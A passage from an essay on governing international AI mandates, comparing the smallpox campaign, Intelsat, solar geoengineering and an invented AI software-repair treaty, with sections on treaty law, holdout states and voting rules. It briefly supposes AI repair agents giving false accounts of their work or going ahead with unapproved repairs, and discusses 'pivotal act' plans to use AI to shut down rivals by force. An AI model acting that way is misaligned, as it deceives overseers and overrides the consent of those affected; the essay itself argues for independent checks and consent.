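A software-repair treaty could leave the same gap. If a health ministry admits the agents but the director of one hospital objects, perhaps because an earlier repair shut down a ward, the treaty should have settled beforehand whether the agents must stay out. The parties could distinguish between containing a danger and treating it. If attackers had taken over the hospital's computers and were using them against other hospitals, the agents could block the hostile traffic from outside the hospital's network, but they would still need the hospital's agreement to change anything on its machines. This quarantine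 could itself do harm, so the hospital would need a quick way to appeal.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the US decision to share one mainly to the Cold War. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and sent the first man into space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President John F. Kennedy asked aides how the country could win the space race. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States already led in communications satellites, so the system could bring a quick victory.

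American officials also wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. The likely alternative was a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries. A network imposed by the United States would have been poor propaganda. Any network also depended on other governments building ground stations or letting Americans build them.

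In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. American negotiators kept the talks out of the UN because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand one vote each. They negotiated instead with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and signed interim agreements in August 1964.

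### Votes that followed the traffic

Each member's share of the votes, and of the capital it had to invest, depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the estimate also counted long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. Later members could receive no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

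The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not make all of them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus another 12.5%, so it needed the support of at least some Europeans. For several of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

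European governments accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when everyone expected its technological lead to be smaller. Those talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They created an assembly in which each country had one vote, but the board that ran the system still voted by share. The weighted voting in MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project is based on this model.

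Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union set up a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small.

Intelsat later lost some of its business to domestic and regional satellite systems, and in the 1990s it lost much of its telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables. Its rules did not allow it to charge poor countries more than rich ones, so competition in rich countries pushed its prices down everywhere. After the Cold War, the United States also had less use for a network that won it friends. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001 and kept a small intergovernmental body to check that it still served countries that depended on it.

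Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that states can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. That seems fair, but the bargain behind Intelsat depended on a lead that everyone expected to shrink. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. It also expects AI to matter far more militarily than satellites did, which would make sharing harder.

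Intelsat's satellites needed radio frequencies, which all countries share. The United States could not get these from its small group of allies, so it had to go to an international body where developing countries also had one vote each. Weighted voting among investors worked for the satellites themselves because a country that disliked Intelsat could decline to build a ground station. The cooling fleet is different because countries could not opt out of the weather it produced.

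### Who decided and who took the risk

The two bodies divided authority and risk quite differently. The last column applies the same questions to the invented software case.

| | Smallpox campaign | Intelsat | AI software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized it | The World Health Assembly, and each government on its own territory | Member governments, by treaty | Participating states, by treaty |
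| Who acted | National health workers with WHO advisers | COMSAT and its contractors, later Intelsat's own management | AI agents run by a state or a joint body |
| Who supervised | Health ministries and WHO, with independent commissions at the end | A committee of members voting by share | A supervisor named in the treaty |
| Who could leave | Governments, though some villagers could not refuse | Members, after giving notice | States, and hospitals if the treaty lets them |
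| Who bore the risk | People in and around infected villages | Members that had invested | Hospitals and their patients |

If an Intelsat satellite failed, most of the loss fell on members that had chosen to invest. The smallpox campaign put its risks on people who had not voted for it, such as villagers in Bihar, though they also gained the most from its success. A joint body for software repair would resemble Intelsat in having a treaty, paying members and a technical task. But if a repair disabled a ventilator, the harm would fall on a patient who, like those villagers, had no say in the project.

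### Human workers and AI agents

A sceptic could object that both bodies worked through people, whom their managers could question and replace. The smallpox campaign told the guards at a patient's house that it would dismiss them all without pay if a supervisor ever found the house unguarded. It also encouraged WHO advisers to leave the programme if they rarely travelled outside the capital. Such threats would not work on software. An AI agent might also give a false account of its work, and if thousands of copies share a fault, replacing one copy with another does not remove it.

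The objection is right about discipline, but the campaign could learn less by asking than the objection implies. After India's first big search, supervisors reported that their workers had covered 90% of the villages. Separate teams found that the workers had reached fewer than half. Some health workers also kept quiet about the reward because they hoped to collect it themselves.

The managers responded by sending independent teams to between 5% and 20% of the places in each area. If the teams found that workers had missed more than 15% of the villages, the whole area had to be searched again. The commissions that certified eradication also relied on independent checks. Indonesia told its commission in 1974 that the members could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most countries followed its example. These checks didn't depend on trusting the workers, so they would suit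 AI agents too, although how inspectors could carry them out on software is a separate problem.

Human judgement did not reliably protect people either. Jones, who believed in the campaign, forced a needle into a woman's arm. An agent that kept to the harm-avoidance floor would have stopped when she refused. But Bhattacharya credits much of the campaign's success to field workers who ignored or reworked plans from Geneva to suit local conditions. An AI agent with that much freedom might repair more hospitals, but its supervisor would find its actions harder to predict.

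Intelsat's members did not completely take over management from COMSAT until 1979, six years after the new agreements took effect. They at least had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which presumably made the change easier. A repair treaty could likewise require any operator to hand over its tools and a record of every change it had made, so that another company's agents, or human engineers, could take over before the hospitals came to depend on a single supplier.

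## What may be done about states that refuse?

Smallpox vaccinators and satellite engineers worked only where a government had let them in. If a state refuses to join an AI mandate, the other states may withhold the programme's benefits from it, limit their own trade with it and insist that it meet its existing duties, but they cannot give it new duties by agreeing among themselves.

A government may refuse because it wants the result but prefers that others pay for it, like a country that enjoys milder summers without paying for the cooling fleet. Another may refuse because it expects the project to harm its people, for example by weakening their monsoon. Most methods of dealing with holdout states were designed for free riders, and they can be unjust to a state that objects to being harmed.

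### What a treaty can do to an outsider

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on a duty only if the parties intended to create one and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to acquire, because Article 36 presumes consent unless the state indicates otherwise. The parties to a software-repair treaty could therefore give every country the right to request a repair, but they could not oblige an outside government to admit the AI agents.

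Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state joined because of an illegal threat or use of force. The Convention has no equivalent rule for economic pressure, so a treaty normally binds a state that joined to escape a trade ban.

Some treaties hurt outsiders without placing any duty on them. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, gives the example of a 1983 coffee agreement whose members limited their imports from non-members. An outside country might sell less coffee as a result, but it could oppose the agreement only by political means. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits work the same way, since the parties restrict their own trade.

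International law protects countries against serious environmental harm from their neighbours, but it gives them no general right to sell coffee abroad. The cooling fleet could therefore give a state stronger grounds for objection than the loss of a coffee customer would. Software repair raises a different difficulty because the agents work inside a country. Schweisfurth argues that states cannot set up a legal regime for a territory unless the government that rules it takes part. Panama, for example, would have to take part in any regime for its canal. The same reasoning would apply to a country's hospital networks.

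### Custom and other claimed exceptions

Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, require a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not last for any particular time. A General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, though it may be evidence of one. A state's failure to react to a practice may also be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

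That could matter for software repair. In 2021, police forces that had taken over Emotet, a network of infected computers, sent an update that removed the malicious program from machines around the world without first asking each owner. Governments seem not to have protested publicly. But one popular clean-up does not amount to a general practice, and many governments probably did not know which machines the update had reached.

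A state can avoid being bound by a new customary rule if it objects while the rule is still forming. The International Law Commission requires this "persistent objector" to state its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. A government that dislikes uninvited repairs should therefore protest early. Schweisfurth thinks a custom binds only the states that have recognized it, so in his view even a government that had kept quiet would not be bound.

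The law on environmental harm already applies to states outside the climate treaties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that every state has a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that has not joined the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has to show that its policies meet this duty. The General Assembly backed the opinion in May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia voted against it, and *UN Climate Resolution* (Firmin, 2026) describes a concerted American campaign to block the text. The votes against probably came too late to exempt any state as a persistent objector, since the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm is decades old.

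This duty hinders the cooling fleet as much as it helps. It gives governments a reason to act against warming, but it requires the fleet's operators to assess the risks to other countries and consult them beforehand.

Some lawyers argue that certain treaties create an "objective regime", an arrangement for an area that everyone must respect. Their examples include demilitarized territories, international canals and Antarctica. Schweisfurth disagrees, arguing that states outside the treaty must respect such an arrangement only if it has become custom or they have accepted it, perhaps tacitly. But the chapter *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues that these treaties may affect outside states even without a customary rule. *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif* takes a middle position, that the parties enforce the Antarctic Treaty indirectly, by using lawful means to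 persuade outside states not to endanger it.

The parties to a cooling treaty could try to persuade states that refuse, but it is much harder to see how they could declare the stratosphere an objective regime, however many parties there were. Schweisfurth makes a similar point about the International Court's 1949 opinion that fifty states could create an organization with legal personality even towards non-members. He objects that the Court gave little justification besides the number of states.

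Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles, as far as is necessary for peace and security. This looks like another exception, but Schweisfurth reads it as a duty of the UN, not of the non-members. The question has little practical importance now that almost every state belongs to the UN, but an AI treaty might copy the clause. If it required its supervisor to "ensure" that outsiders cooperated, the supervisor would have a duty but no new authority over them.

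### States that benefit without paying

The economist Scott Barrett studied free-riding in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In a simplified version of his reasoning, ten identical countries can each spend 5 on cutting pollution, and each one that does so gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that acts alone loses 3. If all ten act, each receives 20 and pays 5, so it gains 15. But if one drops out while the others continue, it receives 18 and pays nothing, so it gains 18.

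A treaty can try to prevent this with a minimum participation clause, which lets it take effect only if enough countries join. If the treaty requires all ten, a country that stays out gets nothing, so it has a reason to join. But the others may not be willing to let the treaty fail. Nine countries that went ahead without the tenth would still gain 13 each, so they would be tempted to rewrite the clause.

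In this example, only a treaty with three members is stable without further pressure. Each member gains 1. If one left, the remaining two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would gain nothing. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it gains 6 outside the treaty and would gain only 3 inside. Together, the ten countries gain 45 of a possible 150.

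Barrett concludes that a treaty needing wide participation must reduce what countries gain by staying out, using penalties that its members would be willing to impose. The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol did this, partly because members had little to lose by applying them.

Software repair is less vulnerable to free-riding, since a country that admits the agents gets safer hospitals at home. But it can still leave others to pay for developing the agents and finding flaws in software that everyone uses. Members could reserve the agents' services for countries that contribute, perhaps with lower fees for poor ones. Withholding the repairs themselves would be harder, because an outsider can copy a published repair, and keeping it secret would leave patients in danger because their country hadn't paid.

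### States that object to being cooled

Cooling the planet creates almost the opposite problem. In *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (2008), Barrett pointed out that reflecting sunlight looks so cheap, compared with cutting emissions, that one country might do it alone. Suppose a fleet costs 1, benefits nine countries by 2 each and harms the tenth by 6. Any of the nine would gain by paying for the whole fleet, so free riders would not prevent the project. The ten countries together come out ahead by 11, and the nine could compensate the tenth for its entire loss. But paying the tenth country afterwards would not mean that it had consented.

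For geoengineering, a treaty is needed mainly to restrain countries that are willing to act. States have agreed on very little so far. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and states had considered the risks. They made an exception for small, controlled scientific studies. The decision, which campaigners often call a moratorium, is not legally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

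A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, which regulates dumping at sea, would create binding rules for some marine geoengineering. At first it would cover only ocean fertilization, which adds nutrients so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide, and would allow this only for research. Two thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it enters into force, and by 2025 only about six of more than fifty had done so. The amendment would not cover particles that aircraft release into the stratosphere.

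Governments have also failed to agree to study the subject together. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, Switzerland and several other countries proposed an assessment of geoengineering and its governance, but withdrew the proposal after objections from the United States, Saudi Arabia and others. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering and withdrew that too. Some governments thought that even an expert group would make the technology look acceptable, and African countries wanted a commitment not to use it.

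The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which academics launched in 2022, calls on governments to promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, permit outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. It also opposes treating solar geoengineering as a climate policy option in international institutions.

Private and national projects have moved faster. In 2025 a British government research agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million. Florida banned weather modification and geoengineering the same year. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders discussed deliberate intervention in the climate at a closed meeting in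 Iceland in November 2026. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly appear to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind.

That same month, the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reported that researchers had concluded international law weighs against using solar geoengineering. Precaution is a strong argument against a technology whose effects on rainfall are uncertain, but it does not clearly settle the matter, because governments may also have to take precautions against warming. The two risks fall on different people, however, and a country worried about heat does not necessarily have the right to decide for a country worried about drought.

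The UN's climate negotiations are unlikely to make that choice soon because they work by consensus. The University of Amsterdam notes that the November 2026 conference in Antalya ended without its main decision. The EU, the Marshall Islands and others had objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Governments would probably find it even harder to agree on a temperature for the whole planet than on a text about the cause of warming.

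### Whether democracy could govern the cooling

*Why Solar Radiation Management Geoengineering and Democracy Won't Mix*, a 2013 paper by Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues, starts from the fact that no community can opt out of a global cooling programme the way it can sometimes keep out a local power station. Researchers also cannot learn the full effects from a small trial, so deploying the technology would itself be the experiment. Szerszynski and colleagues expect the programme to depend on a small circle of experts, and to need strong central control for so long that later voters could hardly reverse it.

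In *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018), Joshua Horton and colleagues reply that a technology does not determine the politics around it. They argue that democratic institutions have managed other difficult technologies, and that experts can advise without ruling. They also deny that democracy includes a right to opt out. A citizen who votes against a tax still has to pay it. They claim that solar geoengineering could be democratic in practice, but do not predict that it would be.

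Horton and colleagues seem right that losing a vote is compatible with democracy. But the comparison with taxes assumes a shared political community, where someone who loses one vote may win the next and can help replace the government. A farmer in India has no such power over a coalition of northern governments. No institution currently makes those governments answerable to the farmer, so the disagreement is partly about whether one could.

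If an AI controller adjusted the releases every day, governments might approve a temperature target with little idea how the controller weighed one region's rainfall against another's. The parties to the treaty could publish the weights and vote on them. That would move the choice from engineers to governments, but countries outside the treaty would still have no say.

### A powerful state outside the common rules

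Deep-sea mining shows what can happen when a state that refuses is strong enough to act alone. Parts of the Pacific seabed are covered with lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national borders the common heritage of mankind and forbids anyone to mine it except under the convention. The International Seabed Authority issues the permits on behalf of its members, of which there are about 170. The United States has never joined the convention.

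In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law on mining the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Within a week, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific. The International Seabed Authority had issued exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining. Its secretary-general and the Chinese government both objected that the United States could not lawfully bypass the Authority. In January 2026 NOAA, the American agency that handles the applications, let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

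The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, and holds that a treaty it never ratified cannot take that freedom away. Critics answer that the ban on unilateral mining has become customary international law. In 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed the common heritage of mankind with no votes against, and the United States voted in favour. The United States has objected since the early 1980s to the mining rules that states later wrote, but it also signed a 1994 agreement revising them. It is therefore uncertain whether a customary ban exists and, if it does, whether the United States is exempt as a persistent objector.

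Writing in 1985, Schweisfurth argues that the convention's seabed rules do not bind outsiders as an objective regime. He points out that states signing a border treaty already have authority over the land on either side, whereas the parties to the convention had none over the international seabed. But he also argues that an outsider may not pick out the convention's benefits, because the parties negotiated it as a package and prohibited reservations.

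The Authority cannot stop an American ship, and an American veto would prevent the Security Council from ordering anyone else to. The Authority's members still have some influence over the companies. Under the convention, they must not recognize rights to minerals mined outside its rules, so they could refuse to import or process the metal. In July 2025 the Authority's council also asked its legal experts to examine whether companies with exploration contracts were complying with them. The Metals Company's subsidiaries hold such contracts, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and could lose them.

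A ban on solar geoengineering would have the same weakness if a powerful country stayed outside it and launched a fleet of aircraft. Influence over a holdout state depends heavily on what it needs from others. The ban's members could refuse to supply aircraft, particles or weather data, but a country that could produce all of these itself might carry on.

### When a refusal needs a good reason

Christiano argues that the law gives states too much freedom to refuse. Some aims are "morally mandatory", meaning that every state has a duty to pursue them and cannot achieve them alone. They include international security, protecting people from serious human rights abuses, avoiding global environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty and maintaining a decent trading system. In Christiano's view, a state that declines to cooperate on one of these aims owes the other states an explanation,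 whereas a person may decline to join a hiking club without giving any reason.

The explanation does not have to be correct, but reasonable people must be able to accept it as a serious one. A state may say that the treaty would not work and propose something better, or that the cost would be crushing or severely unfair. Christiano rules out three kinds of refusal:

- irrational refusals, which contradict the great majority of scientific opinion
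- unscrupulous ones, in which a state relies on others' efforts or will not bear any share of the burden
- self-defeating ones, in which a state holds out for its preferred plan and so wrecks a plan that would help everyone

Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, describes a "qualified immunity" under which a state that refuses in good faith remains free of the obligation. If a state has no acceptable reason to refuse, others may pressure it to join, or perhaps even coerce it, so far as this is proportionate and prudent. Christiano also requires the treaty to come from fair negotiations among states that represent their people, so a bad refusal is not enough to justify forcing a treaty on a country.

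He keeps a large role for consent because nobody knows the best way to achieve most of these aims. If states may refuse, different groups can try different methods and learn from the results. This works well for software repair, where one group could use AI agents and another human engineers, but badly for cooling, because two groups cannot try two temperatures in the same atmosphere. Uncertainty about cooling also makes it easier, however, for a government to have a reasonable objection.

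Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined whether states have moved away from consent in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law itself still rests largely on consent. But powerful states increasingly go around it, using informal bodies and unilateral measures in which consent matters less and the hierarchy among states is often pronounced. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, a group of mostly wealthy governments, sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fall short. A listed country may lose access to foreign banks even if it never agreed to the standards.

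Krisch's findings weaken the idea that insisting on consent keeps weak states safe, though they cannot show that these methods are legitimate. If formal agreement is blocked, stronger states may use their markets to apply pressure instead. Christiano could argue that public rules about which refusals are acceptable would be better than pressure without rules.

Someone has to decide which refusals are unacceptable, and whoever does so gains the power that the consent requirement was meant to limit. Christiano gives the decision to the community of states and admits the danger of "a kind of neo-imperial imposition" by powerful ones. Álvarez (2016), in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, observes that a coalition coercing an irresponsible state would act like a court over "less reasonable parties". Its authority would come from the value of the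 goal, not from the consent of the state it was judging. But a court is supposed to have no stake in the case, and a coalition that wanted to fly the cooling fleet would have a stake in how it judged the countries that refused.

The pressure would also fall harder on weak states than on powerful ones. The United States has rejected international controls on AI, and few governments are in a position to punish it for that. A small country with a much better reason for refusing might give in after a month of trade restrictions. An independent panel could reduce the problem by judging the refusal before any state imposed penalties, especially if the programme's organizers could not choose the panel's members. Powerful states might ignore the panel, but it could still keep the people inconvenienced by a weak state's refusal from dismissing its objection as irrational.

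### A refusal of software repair

If a government refuses the repair agents, the treaty gives them no right to enter its networks. The French security company Sekoia followed this approach in 2024. It had taken over a server, and infected computers in more than 170 countries were contacting that server for instructions. Sekoia could have ordered the malicious program to delete itself, but that meant acting on computers in other countries, so it offered the deletion tool to national authorities and let each decide whether to use it. Some machines stayed infected as a result, but no government had to accept a repair it had not approved.

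The parties would still have many lawful options. They could offer the agents for free, publish repairs, or give the holdout state's engineers the tools to do the work themselves. They could also require any company that sells medical software in their markets to fix the flaws the agents find. The company would probably send the same update to all its customers, so hospitals in the holdout state could install it without admitting a foreign agent. This would be a fairly mild form of the market power that Krisch describes, because each hospital could still decline the update.

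A government that fears spying has an obviously reasonable ground to refuse a foreign AI system, so Christiano's argument would not justify forcing it to admit one. He asks such a government to offer an alternative, and it could have its own staff repair its hospitals' computers. It would have a much weaker case for doing nothing while criminals used those computers to attack other countries. States already have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate other states' rights. If the government breached that duty, an injured state could block traffic from the government's networks. It could also take proportionate countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state comply, such as suspending a trade concession.

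Entering the networks could be lawful in a real emergency, but only within narrow limits. Under the law of state responsibility, a state can plead necessity if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and did not seriously impair an essential interest of another state. An agent might meet that test if it stopped an attack in progress on a neighbour's power grid, changed nothing else and then left, but it would not if it stayed to repair the rest of the hospital's software. Even in an emergency, an agent that kept to the harm-avoidance floor would have to work from outside the networks unless the state had consented.

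### A refusal of cooling

A state that wants the cooling but won't pay for it is usually a minor problem. The operators cannot withhold the cooling, but they can deny the state a vote on the temperature and a share of the contracts. They could also restrict trade with it, within the limits of their other treaties, although Barrett's reasoning suggests they would rarely do so if the fleet were cheap.

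If a state objects because it expects to lose rainfall, an agreement among the others does not permit them to cause that loss. Flying only over their own territory and the high seas would not stop the effects from crossing the objecting state's border, and the duty to prevent serious environmental harm would still apply. Necessity would be a poor defence because, even if the operators proved that warming put them in grave danger, a failed monsoon would seriously impair an essential interest of the country that suffered it.

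Christiano's argument does not fill this gap. Avoiding environmental catastrophe is a mandatory aim, but solar cooling is only one disputed means to it, and a government may reasonably prefer faster emission cuts. Suppose a large oil exporter objects to solar cooling and also refuses to cut emissions. Other states could then press it to do its share, but they would not be entitled to dry out its farms with solar cooling, because a state can lose the right to refuse to help without losing its protection against harm.

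The organizers would therefore have to offer terms that the objecting state could accept. They could offer insurance that pays out whenever rainfall drops below an agreed level, so that farmers do not have to prove whether the fleet, ordinary weather or greenhouse gases caused the drought. They could also start with a very small amount of cooling and give the country most at risk the power to halt any increase. Some governments might still refuse because they distrusted the promises or thought no payment could replace a harvest, and the organizers would then have no permission to fly.

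## How many states must agree, and how much should each vote count?

A government that wanted the cooling badly enough might launch a fleet without permission. Requiring every state to agree would forbid that, but it would also let a single mistaken or greedy government block a useful programme. One economic model supports a rule in between, which would require a large majority to increase the cooling but a much smaller share of the votes to reduce it. States would still have to decide how much each vote counts, and that choice can reverse the result, since two thirds of the UN's members can represent less than 9% of humanity.

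### When any one state can act

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough estimate that cooling the planet would cost $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay by itself.

Suppose several governments could each launch a fleet, and each would do so only if it believed the world as a whole would benefit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such governments would still launch too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. This happens because every estimate contains some error, and the fleet flies as soon as the most optimistic government is convinced, whatever the others think.

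In the model, each government's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If p is the chance that one government mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of N governments does so is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), p is about 16%. The chance that at least one government acts is then about 50% with four governments and about 97% with twenty.

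The risk in this model comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, not from selfish or unusually rash governments. With five governments, the chance of a harmful launch is about 58% if any one of them may act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the government with the tallest leader decide, would bring that back down to 16%. A majority vote does better still because it depends on the middle estimate. It lowers the chance to about 3%, provided the governments respect the result.

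A government that cannot arrange a vote can still correct for the curse by asking what it would believe if every other government able to act had considered the question and decided against it. In one version of the model, if only one government could act, it should do so whenever it estimates that the action's value is above zero. If two could act, the threshold for each rises to 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and if four could, to about the full size of one. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect everyone who acts independently, since people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real decision-makers can make this correction reliably, which is one reason to prefer a vote.

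Defying the majority has sometimes done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. The cooling fleet also differs from a leak, because people can weigh and dispute leaked information but cannot opt out of a change in the weather.

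An AI programme could recreate the curse even with a single operator. Suppose a thousand repair agents each consider a risky repair that the hospital has not approved, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If they decide independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead. Copies of the same model might instead all make the same mistake, which would happen less often but do much more damage. An agent that kept to the harm-avoidance floor would leave the decision to the hospital.

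### One team, one decisive act

AI safety researchers have debated an extreme form of acting alone called a "pivotal act," a single large action that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. Some people held that the best way to avoid a catastrophe was for one team with a safe and very capable AI to shut down every rival project, by force if necessary.

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that even planning a pivotal act does harm. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), explains that a company with such a plan would frighten its rivals into hurrying to build powerful AI first. The company would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its managers would have reason to worry that these employees might one day turn on them.

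Critch would rather have many companies and states each make part of the change. He thinks this is safer, because the world does not change all at once, and easier, because it causes less alarm. His main example includes a much more secure internet. States could build this gradually, much as in the software case, with each state allowing repairs to its own networks.

Some readers replied that Critch had listed the downsides of acting alone without comparing the two plans' chances of success. They thought getting all the major governments to act together might be far harder. They pointed out that governments had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although that danger is much easier to understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, commented that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would still have to monitor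 the world's computers and deal with countries that refused. MIRI's later draft treaty addresses these problems through inspections and sanctions.

Permission may be as hard to get as the readers think, but that does not entitle a company to act without it. A team could claim an emergency if it was certain that only its own action could prevent a disaster. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to doubt that certainty, because the first team to act would probably be the one most convinced that its AI was safe.

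### When any one state can refuse

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one government can stop a plan. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he stays dead. Their modern examples are treaties that every signatory must ratify and the Security Council veto.

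Suppose a proposal would be good for everyone, and each of 193 states independently has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that they all agree is 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14%, so a unanimity rule would block about 86% of good proposals. Five veto holders, each with a 10% chance of error, would block about 41%.

If those five decided by majority instead, they would reject a good proposal less than 1% of the time. But if each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful plan, they would approve almost one harmful plan in a hundred by majority, compared with one in 100,000 under unanimity. Unanimity therefore makes sense if approving a harmful plan would be far worse than rejecting a good one.

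These figures assume that states err independently. If all 193 relied on one scientific study that had a 1% chance of misleading them, they would object together, and unanimity would block only 1% of good proposals, the same as any other rule. If two of the five veto holders always judged alike, the five would block 34% instead of 41%. A shared adviser, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, could make each state less likely to err. But when the panel was wrong, it might mislead most states at once, and a majority vote would not correct the mistake.

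A government that privately favours a plan may still threaten to block it unless the others pay. Such threats are more likely when every state has a veto, because each government can then demand payment for its consent. If two thirds of the states are enough, the organizers can refuse and look for another vote. But they can also proceed without a government that objects because it fears the plan will disrupt its monsoon, even if that fear is justified.

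### A voting rule for the amount of cooling

Weitzman starts from such conflicts of interest. He calls the government that wants the most cooling the "free driver", because it would set the temperature for everyone if it acted alone. Cooling is cheap, so the free driver would do too much of it, unlike free riders, who do too little of a costly task.

In Weitzman's model, each state has a preferred amount of cooling, and it loses *a* for each unit below that amount and *b* for each unit above it. For simplicity, this example treats the states as equal in size. If cooling rises slightly from a level that a share *s* of the states wants to exceed, each of those states gains *a* per unit and each of the others loses *b*. The total loss falls if *s* × *a* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *b*, or equivalently if *s* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). The total loss is therefore smallest at the highest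 level of cooling that at least a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the states wants to reach.

Weitzman proposes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little. An increase in cooling should then need 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the votes, while a reduction should need only 25%. A more cautious person who put the ratio at four to one would require 80% for an increase, and someone who put it at two to one would require two thirds. If both errors were equally harmful, an ordinary majority would be enough for either change.

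In a hypothetical example, ten equal states want 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 degrees of cooling. Each tenth of a degree below the amount a state wants does it 1 unit of harm, and each tenth above does it 3. The table shows the outcome if the states begin with no cooling and increase it one tenth of a degree at a time.

| Who can increase the cooling | Resulting cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
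| Any one state | 0.9 degrees | 135 |
| A simple majority | 0.4 degrees | 45 |
| Three quarters of the states | 0.2 degrees | 37 |
| All states together | None | 45 |

Under the three-quarters rule, cooling stops at 0.2 degrees because only seven states want 0.3. States also can't lower that level, because only two want less cooling and a quarter of the votes requires three states. Letting any one state act is by far the worst rule, and it leaves everyone except the free driver with more cooling than they want.

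### What the rule assumes

Weitzman calls his assumptions very strong. In the model, every state loses at the same two rates, and losses grow in a straight line, so no particular degree of cooling triggers a disaster. But if the state that wants no cooling would lose its monsoon, and so lost 30 per tenth of a degree instead of 3, the best outcome would be no cooling, because the other nine states together gain only 9 from the first tenth. The vote would still produce 0.2 degrees of cooling, because votes record how much cooling each state wants but not how much it stands to lose. States at risk of severe harm would therefore need some protection besides their votes, such as a right to halt increases.

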